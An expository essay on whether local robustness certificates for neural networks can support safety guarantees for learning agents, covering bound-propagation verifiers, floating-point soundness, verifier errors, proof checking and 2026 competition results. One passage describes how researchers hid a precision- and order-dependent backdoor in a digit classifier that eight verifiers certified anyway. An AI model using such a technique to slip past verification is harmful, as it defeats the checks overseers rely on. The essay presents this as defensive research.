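# Can Local Robustness Certificates Support Behavioral Safety Guarantees for Learning Agents?

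## From a bounded-input certificate to a claim about behavior

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays within stated limits whenever its input changes by no more than a stated amount. Researchers developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, after the discovery in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Engineers now also use neural networks to control robots, vehicles and energy systems, where the main concern is what the whole system does over minutes or months. The question is how far proofs about single outputs can support guarantees about behavior, and what else must be true for them to do so.

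### Networks, policies and trajectories

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor) into another (such as a score for each possible label or a steering command). Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results together with an offset, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The multipliers and offsets are the network's weights. Training changes f by adjusting the weights until the outputs suit the task.

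An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The state is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at a given moment. The policy is the function, here usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, commonly models this interaction as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward that counts for less the later it comes. Running the policy produces a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, in which each state leads to an action and each action to a new state.

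An agent's action helps determine its next observation, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) treat this difference as central. They point out that small errors can accumulate over a long run, so a policy that is locally robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state.

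### What a certificate proves

Neural network verification in general asks whether an output property ψ holds for every input in some set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe local robustness as the most widely studied case. Fix one input x and a radius ε. A local robustness certificate is a proof that

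for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the output f(x′) satisfies ψ.

The inputs x′ that the condition covers make up the perturbation set. The double bars stand for distance, which depends on the norm chosen. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel, so a radius of 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01 at once. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is ordinary straight-line distance. For a classifier, ψ usually requires the top-scoring label to be the same as at x. For a policy, ψ might require the action to stay the same, or a steering command to stay between two limits.

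The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier, and it typically computes outer limits on the network's possible outputs. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe the two standards for judging a verifier. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one, given enough time, proves or refutes every property. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown", which is not evidence that a bad input exists.

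A local certificate is easily confused with global robustness, which requires the same stability around every possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that no classifier on real-valued inputs can strictly meet this requirement unless it gives every input the same label. On a line between two inputs with different labels, the label must switch somewhere, and at that point robustness fails for every ε above zero. A proof about one particular x still holds when robustness fails elsewhere, so the paper goes too far in concluding that robustness certification is futile. Other researchers make a weaker form of global robustness achievable by letting the classifier abstain near its boundaries, so that any two nearby inputs get the same label unless the classifier abstains on one of them.

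Robustness can also be measured by running the best known attack on each test input and counting how often the classifier still gives the right label. Mangal and colleagues note that this figure is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may be found later. The share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and provably robust is a lower bound, which holds against any future attack of the same kind.

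Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the label, but the original label may be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, yet it can be certified everywhere. An accurate network can also lack certificates. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers on images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged about 99.5 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier could prove an average of 54.3 percent of the test inputs robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

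### Guarantees about trajectories

A behavioral guarantee is a proved statement about whole trajectories of an agent in its environment. The most common kind is a safety guarantee, which means that for every starting state s₀ in some set, the state s_t is safe at every time t. Others concern success, for example that a robot always reaches its charger within a hundred steps.

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the difference between local and trajectory properties with a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the local property is that "forward" never scores highest among the robot's three actions for any lidar reading within a small distance of the expected one. An ordinary verifier can check this without a description of the room. The trajectory property is that no run from any permitted start ends in a collision, and checking it requires knowing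 how the robot moves and where the obstacles are. For a single decision, robustness and safety can coincide. If "forward" is the unsafe action and the policy turns, then proving that nearby readings also produce a turn proves both for that step.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee of safe behavior needs a specification of which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how actions lead to effects, and a verifier that checks the agent against both. Without the world model, one can verify only how the agent's outputs relate to its inputs, while harm usually lies in what those outputs cause.

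### A cart and a wall

A toy example shows the gap precisely. A cart runs along a track with a wall at position 10. At each step it moves 1 forward or 1 back. Its sensor is off by at most 0.5, so when the cart is at 6, the sensor may read anything from 5.5 to 6.5. The cart starts at 0, and its owner wants a guarantee that it never reaches 10.

The policy "always move forward 1" ignores the reading, so its action at x′ equals its action at x for every reading and every radius. The certificate therefore holds everywhere, but the cart still hits the wall on its tenth step.

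The policy "move forward 1 if the reading is below 8, otherwise move back 1" keeps the cart safe even though it is not robust everywhere. With ε = 0.5, robustness fails at every reading from 7.5 up to 8.5. At 7.8, for instance, the action is "forward", but at 8.2, which is inside the perturbation set, it is "back". No sound verifier could certify the policy at these readings, because the property is false there. Yet the cart never gets past 9.5. It moves forward only when the reading is below 8, so its true position is below 8.5 and the move ends below 9.5. A backward move takes it away from the wall.

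Local robustness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. If the cart turns back at a reading of T instead of 8, it can move forward from any true position below T + 0.5 and arrive anywhere below T + 1.5, so it is safe exactly when T is at most 8.5. A threshold of 8 is safe and a threshold of 9 is not, even though the two policies are equally robust, since each lacks robustness only in a band of width 1 around its threshold. Whether a threshold is safe depends on the length of a step and the position of the wall, and neither appears in the definition of a certificate.

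Still, the safety argument for the threshold of 8 includes a certificate. At any true position of 8.5 or more, every reading within 0.5 of that position is at least 8 and so produces "back". This is a bounded-input proof as defined above, with ψ chosen as "the cart moves back". It is useful because it covers the right action at the positions where safety depends on that action, and because the argument combines it with a description of how the cart moves.

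Aircraft collision avoidance is a less artificial case. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers stored its decisions in a large table, and a later proposal compressed the table into 45 small neural networks, which became a common test problem for verifiers. Most of that work checked single evaluations of a network, such as whether it commands a turn when another aircraft is dead ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead combined the networks with equations of flight and searched backward from collisions to see whether any permitted starting position led to one. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still usually found a near mid-air collision in under a minute.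 In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Because the sensors were assumed to be perfect, robustness to sensor noise could not have prevented these collisions.

The cart's other lesson, that a robustness failure need not be a safety failure, also applies in practice. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue that not every input that fools a self-driving car's vision network leads to harm, because the rest of the car may correct or tolerate the error. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) accordingly defines an input as adversarial only if it makes the whole system violate its specification.

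### Why the inference is attractive

One reason to still seek behavioral guarantees from certificates is that tests can miss failures that only proofs can rule out. Bak and Tran also tested the collision-avoidance networks with random simulation. For aircraft closing on each other vertically, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found an average of 0.07 unsafe encounters per batch. More than ninety of the batches therefore contained no unsafe encounters, even though the system was unsafe. Deliberate attempts to break a system can miss failures too. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Mangal and colleagues see certificates as the way out of a cycle in which each new defense lasts only until someone devises a stronger attack.

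Local robustness certificates are also convenient. Verification of single decisions is the most mature branch of the field, according to Marzari and colleagues, and it needs no model of the environment. Nor does the engineer have to specify correct behavior. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that fully specifying the right output for images or text is often impractical or impossible, while local robustness can be defined with only an example, a distance and a radius. If certificates did add up to a behavioral guarantee, existing tools would provide it without anyone having to define harm or model the environment.

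There is modest evidence that robustness can improve system safety. Mangal and colleagues infer this from studies of systems that steer by camera. In these studies, more accurate vision networks allowed stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole system, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at the inputs where they were robust. But the inference relies on this correlation between robustness and accuracy, and the studies supplied separate proofs about the rest of the system. Mangal and colleagues also say that whether a robust model makes the larger system safe is relatively unexplored.

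### Six premises

Suppose an engineer has certificates for a policy's decisions and wants to conclude that the agent never enters an unsafe state. The argument would have to go roughly as follows.

1. The proof is true of the system as it runs.
2. The bounds are tight enough to be informative, and a computer can find them for a network of the size in use.
3. Bounds on single decisions combine into a bound on the whole trajectory.
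4. The inputs that the agent meets in use lie inside certified perturbation sets.
5. The behavior that the certificates establish is itself safe.
6. The weights in use are the weights that the verifier checked.
7. Therefore the agent satisfies the behavioral guarantee.

The always-forward cart fails only the fifth of these premises, and that is enough to wreck it. The cart that turns back at 8 fails the fourth, because no certificate of an unchanged action exists for readings near its threshold, but it is still safe. So an agent may be safe even when a premise fails, but the engineer can't use this argument to show that it is.

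The proof must be true of the system as it runs, but a verifier examines a mathematical description of a network. Alberti and colleagues give two ways the description and the running program can differ. Most verification tools express specifications in exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers. The surrounding software also often rescales inputs before the network receives them, a step that the specification may leave out. If the cart's software converted centimeters to meters before calling the policy, a radius of 0.5 would mean half a centimeter before the conversion and half a meter after it.

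Tightness is how close a computed bound is to the true worst case. Suppose a cart's network outputs a speed that varies between 0.9 and 1.1 over some perturbation set. A verifier that reports a range of −3 to 5 is correct, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The premise links tightness to size because improving one leaves less computing time for the other.

An agent differs most from a classifier in how its decisions combine over a trajectory. A certificate limits one action, but that action changes the state from which the agent makes its next decision. The engineer therefore needs to show that the permitted deviations do not accumulate. The cart that turns back at 8 never leaves the set of positions below 9.5 once it is inside, which control theorists call a forward invariant set.

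Coverage matters because each certificate applies only to inputs near one reference input. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes the usual practice as treating data as the specification, where researchers certify a small neighborhood around each labeled example. A working agent meets inputs that nobody collected beforehand, and the certificates support a claim about its behavior on those inputs only if they also fall inside the certified neighborhoods.

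Whether the certified behavior is safe depends on ψ and on the policy's action at the reference input. A proof that an action will not change is useful only if the action was a good one, and a policy can pursue the wrong goal very consistently.

The last premise, about the weights, is needed because a certificate is a theorem about one particular function. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers with the same architecture and training set, yet the share of inputs that the verifier could certify differed by 83 percentage points between the best and the worst. An agent that keeps learning after deployment changes its function with every update, so a certificate issued before an update describes a network that is no longer running.

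## How the bounds are computed and how tight they are

Verifiers usually compute outer bounds on a network's outputs because finding the exact range takes too long. The main methods differ in how much information they keep about how the units' values are related, and a network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to show the difference by hand.

### Three methods on one small network

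Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is the perturbation set of radius 1 around the input (0, 0) under the ℓ∞ norm. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose y is the speed of a cart, and the safety argument requires a proof that y never exceeds 2.5. The property is true because the maximum of y is 2, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on the method it uses.

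Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. Suppose y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. IBP gives both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ the range [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each range into [0, 2], and adding the two gives [0, 4] for y. The upper limit of 4 is valid, but it is twice the true maximum of 2. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second at the same time. IBP cannot rule this out because it keeps only a range for each unit and does not track that the units share their inputs.

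Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that IBP's intervals can widen exponentially with the number of layers. They measured the effect on digit classifiers by replacing a tighter method with IBP in some of the hidden layers. The output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, keeps track of the inputs. It bounds each unit by a straight-line function instead of a range. When the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve. With l = −2 and u = 2 the line is z/2 + 1, so

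y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs.

Lower limits work the same way, except that we can use any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1, since such a line never rises above the ReLU curve. A slope of 1/2 in both units gives y ≥ x₁, and so a lower limit of −1, while a slope of 0 in both gives the true minimum, 0. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the limit, much as training adjusts weights. It can't lower this network's upper limit of 3, because the upper line is fixed.

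IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound turns them into a complete method by splitting the problem into cases by whether a unit's input is positive or negative. Within each case, that unit's ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. In the example, if x₁ + x₂ is negative, then h₁ is 0 and CROWN's limit on y falls to 2. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the limit is still 3, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Then y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. Every case therefore has a limit of 2, which is the true maximum.

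A verifier should also use the sign conditions that define each case. When both units are on, y equals 2x₁, which could be as low as −2 if x₁ could be −1. But both sums cannot be positive there. β-CROWN builds the conditions into the bound by subtracting multiples of quantities that the case guarantees to be nonnegative:

2x₁ ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1 the right side is 0, so the lower limit rises from −2 to 0. Earlier verifiers called a separate linear-programming solver to use such conditions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) reports that its method makes complete verification up to a thousand times faster than that approach.

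The table shows what each method can establish about the cart's speed.

| Method | Upper limit on y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN, α-CROWN | 3 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Branch-and-bound | 2 | proved | proved | refuted |

Only branch-and-bound proves the limit of 2.5 that the safety argument needs. It also disproves the limit of 1.5, with the input (1, 0) as a counterexample. However, it may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n undecided units.

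### Theoretical limits on tightness

Researchers hoped to avoid most of this splitting by approximating each unit better. For a single ReLU with a known input range, the tightest convex description is a triangle, in which the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. Even with the full triangle for both units, a solver cannot get the bound below 3 in the example, because at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the triangles allow each unit an output of 1.5, while the true output is 1.

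Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that the same kind of limit holds for a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and several others that had seemed distinct. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the family allows for networks that classify digits and small photographs, and these were only slightly better than the bounds from existing fast methods. The smallest successful perturbation that an attack found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that a verifier could certify. Weak attacks might account for part of that gap, but where an exact solver could compute the true share of vulnerable inputs, the best bounds were not much closer to it than those from the fast methods.

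The barrier applies to verifiers that approximate each ReLU separately as a function of its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a way past it that still treats one neuron at a time but bounds each neuron in terms of its separate inputs. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ is at most 1 + x₂ and h₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting. The method won't always tighten the bound this much, but the example shows that the barrier applies to a family of methods and not to incomplete verification in general.

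IBP has stricter limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three labeled points on a line and require robustness around each point up to the border with its neighbor. A network with one hidden layer can meet these requirements, but IBP cannot prove all of them for any ReLU network. For networks with one hidden layer, IBP also fails at smaller radii. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart, IBP cannot prove robustness at radius 0.5, halfway to the border, for nine or more of them, whatever the weights.

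Mirman and colleagues present these theorems as an explanation of why certified accuracy had stalled, but that seems too strong. The result for three points requires proofs right up to the border, while the usual tests use a fixed, small radius. Earlier work that they cite also shows that deeper networks can approximate functions in a form that IBP analyzes well. The theorems do show that a network can be robust even though IBP cannot prove it, even if training can choose any weights.

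Another approach uses the Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. A verifier can certify a classifier at radius ε if the top label's score leads every other score by more than εK. This check takes very little computation once K is known. The cart's network has K = 2 under the ℓ∞ norm and outputs 0 at the origin, which gives the exact limit y ≤ 2. A common shortcut is to multiply separate constants for the two layers, which gives K = 4 and the looser limit y ≤ 4.

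Even with an exact K, certification may miss some robust points. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that Lipschitz-based certification under the ℓ₂ norm is incomplete for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLUs. Where the boundary between two labels has a corner, the points at distance ε from it form a rounded curve. The certified regions of a piecewise-linear network always have flat boundaries, which cannot follow that curve exactly, so some robust points near the corner are left out.

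Leino estimates the loss by considering a cube of width ε opposite a corner where d flat surfaces meet at right angles. Without extra units to round off the corner, the method certifies nothing in the cube, even in the best case. In two dimensions, about 79 percent of the cube is within ε of the boundary, so the loss is modest. In ten dimensions, only about 0.25 percent is, so nearly every point the method rejects there is robust. Images have thousands of dimensions, though a real boundary need not have corners this sharp in all of them.

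The limitation comes from the method and the network together. Leino also proves that for any boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary allows a Lipschitz certificate at every robust point. In such a function, the score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. A ReLU network can approximate this function only with additional units, so Leino suggests smooth activation functions. With either type of activation, tight certificates come from training the network to be easy to certify.

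### Certified training and its cost

Mirman and colleagues note that for a network trained in the usual way, verifiers can certify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Certified training addresses this by putting the bounds into the training objective. For each training example, the program computes limits on the network's scores over the whole perturbation set, then adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores highest even in the worst case those limits allow. This makes the network more robust and easier to bound.

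Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy on undisturbed inputs, because the weights have to suit the verifier as well as the task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives figures for six networks that represent the current state of the art. All six use MTL-IBP, a method that combines an objective based on attacks with one based on IBP. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has two hundred classes. A radius of 2/255 lets each color value change by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the share of test images for which the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

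| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

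Ordinary classifiers score above 95 percent on CIFAR-10. The CNN-7 trained for a radius of 2/255 scores more than 11 points lower, and the one trained for 8/255 scores about 38 points lower. About a third of the test images still lack a certificate for the right label at the smaller radius, and nearly two-thirds lack one at the larger. An agent that relied on such a classifier would need some other argument for those inputs. Progress has also been slow. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.5 percent in 2021, according to Mirman and colleagues, and the best network in the table reaches 66.04 percent.

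Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the verifier certified 60.28 percent of images for the wide network and 66.04 percent for the standard one, but it ran out of time on far more of the wide network's images. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, the figures would be 74.61 and 72.62 percent, so a verifier that resolved more of them could reverse the ranking. The competition's organizers drew 60 test cases from the six networks and deliberately included many hard ones. The best tool settled 38 of the 60.

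### Whether the theorem holds for the running program

Verifiers that account for rounding usually do so only to ensure that their bounds enclose the exact-arithmetic result. The deployed program also rounds, so its output can still fall outside those bounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish "theoretical soundness", where the bounds enclose the exact result, from "practical soundness", where they enclose every output the deployed program can produce.

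The exact network and the program that runs it differ because rounded addition depends on precision and order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. If the order is changed to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the result is 1 in both. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. A verifier that used perfect arithmetic would not solve the problem, because its bounds would still be for the exact network and not the program in use.

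Szász and colleagues exploited this to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. They added a neuron that computes a sum of this kind and connected it so that one of the two results makes the classifier mislabel its inputs. One version labeled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another version, which depended on the order of addition, labeled 0.11 percent correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same library.

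Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight well-known verifiers. All eight detected the easiest backdoor but missed the precision-dependent one and the hardest order-dependent one, so they issued certificates that a deployed network could violate. Some verifiers detected a backdoor of medium difficulty, but the researchers attribute this to luck, since nothing in the verifiers' methods guarantees it.

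These networks were built to deceive, and the hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments tested. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the output slightly, and an engineer might allow for this by proving a limit of 2.4 when the required limit is 2.5. This margin supports a guarantee only if someone has bounded the rounding error on the actual machine, and it does not protect against a supplier who designs the weights to get past it.

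Practical soundness is possible under strong assumptions. If the program always uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations, IBP that follows exactly those steps encloses the program's output. These conditions are easier to meet for a robot with fixed hardware than for a model on shared servers. When the order of operations can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is computationally intractable in general.

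### Errors in the verifiers

The verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on common test problems, gives some idea of how often they make errors. Until 2026 its organizers accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues now require the counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they compute the output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organizers do not use the result to penalize another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so the answer in very close cases still depends on the machine.

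In the main track, the organizers counted at least one incorrect answer from eight of the thirteen tools. These errors include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 errors, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems correctly and made one error, on a set of problems designed with hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors, though its developers had built it in two months, largely with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

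A clean record is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For one set of 200 problems on image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no tool refuted any of its proofs. But the set's designers had already removed most problems for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. We therefore can't tell from the score whether ACT's result is a real advance or a mistake.

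### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier refutes a property, it can output a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. To make a positive answer equally checkable, the verifier has to output a proof. The 2025 paper *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that engineers then need to trust only a small program that checks the proof, not the large, heavily optimized verifier.

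In the cart's network, one case of such a proof is that both units are on, so y equals 2x₁. If y exceeded 2.5, then 2x₁ would exceed 2.5. But x₁ is at most 1, and doubling gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, a contradiction. The checker needs only the multiplier 2 for this case. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A full proof lists the cases from branch-and-bound with multipliers for each, and the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the multipliers produce a contradiction in each one.

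*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proofs of this kind to the Marabou verifier. If rounding leads Marabou to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The original checker was a C++ program that might also make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) therefore presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language that also let the developers prove the checker's mathematics correct, including Farkas's lemma. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that the check involves no rounding.

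The main obstacle is proof size. If every true property had a proof of manageable length, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The proofs that verifiers produce can be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, which cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent but made verification 7 to 20 percent slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing tools cannot produce proofs when they speed up verification by replacing a network with a smaller approximation. It proposes proving the property for the smaller network, then proving that this network's limits enclose those of the original.

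Another option is to prove the verifier correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides a problem into regions. Their proof covers a formal model of that engine, but not the interchangeable routines that analyze each region. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for positive answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

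A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but the theorem may still be about exact arithmetic. A correct checker would accept a valid proof about one of the backdoored digit classifiers, because the network is robust in exact arithmetic. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by using one formal definition of a network, written in the proof language Lean, to run it, verify it and check certificates. The proof still does not cover the fast numerical routines that do the arithmetic on real hardware.

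## How far certification scales

The cart's network in the last section has two hidden units, so branch-and-bound needs at most four cases to settle any question about it. A network with 300 hidden units allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers skip nearly all of them on many networks, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think no verifier can do so on every network.

### Why exact verification is hard

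Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether the perturbation set contains an input whose output violates the property. It is in NP because every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A list of which units are on is enough, since fixing that list makes the network linear, and linear programming can then find a violating input if there is one. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

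The hardness half of the proof shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause at once. To turn a formula into a network, let each variable range over [0, 1], with 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the example clause the unit

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

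With inputs of 0 and 1, this unit equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Subtracting all the clause units from 1 gives an output y₁ that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Fractional inputs such as 0.5 could also bring y₁ to 1, so a second output, y₂, adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, over all the variables. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

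The input set here is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5, so this is an ordinary bounded-input question. A verifier that could answer all such questions quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. A certificate is a "no" answer, which may not have a short proof, as noted in the discussion of proof size.

The theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks. It does not identify those networks or show how common they are, so how well verification scales on useful networks has to be tested empirically. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a solution for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

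### What the 2026 competition settled

The competition's problems cover a wide range of sizes. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on seven sets of these problems. "Inputs" is the number of values that can vary, and "open" is the number of problems the tool did not settle.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
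| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

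The ACAS Xu networks each have 300 hidden units in six layers. When Katz and colleagues first verified them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organizers allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools settled all 186, with α,β-CROWN usually taking a few seconds. The speedup is large even after allowing for faster hardware. Networks that control a physical system from a few measurements are often about this size, so for many such agents the time needed to compute a single certificate is no longer the obstacle.

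Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tools settled every problem on the lattice networks, including those with tens of millions of parameters, because these networks have only two inputs and their weights are mostly zero. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the vision transformer problems open, even though the vision transformers are a thousand times smaller than the largest lattice networks.

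The VGG16 result in the table shows that a verifier can process a network that has 138 million parameters and takes full-sized photographs, but it gives much less information about how large a disturbance such a network provably withstands. The network's 18 properties range from changes to one pixel value to changes to all 150,528 values at once. α,β-CROWN proved every one, with an average allowance of 20 minutes each, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. However, a change to one pixel leaves most of the network's units firmly on or off, and a verifier needs no approximation for those units. A proof about all the pixels can also be easy if the radius is tiny, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii.

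In the traffic-sign classifiers, most weights and activations are either +1 or −1 so that the networks can run on small devices in cars. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties for these networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A better verifier could not prove those 36 properties, because they are false.

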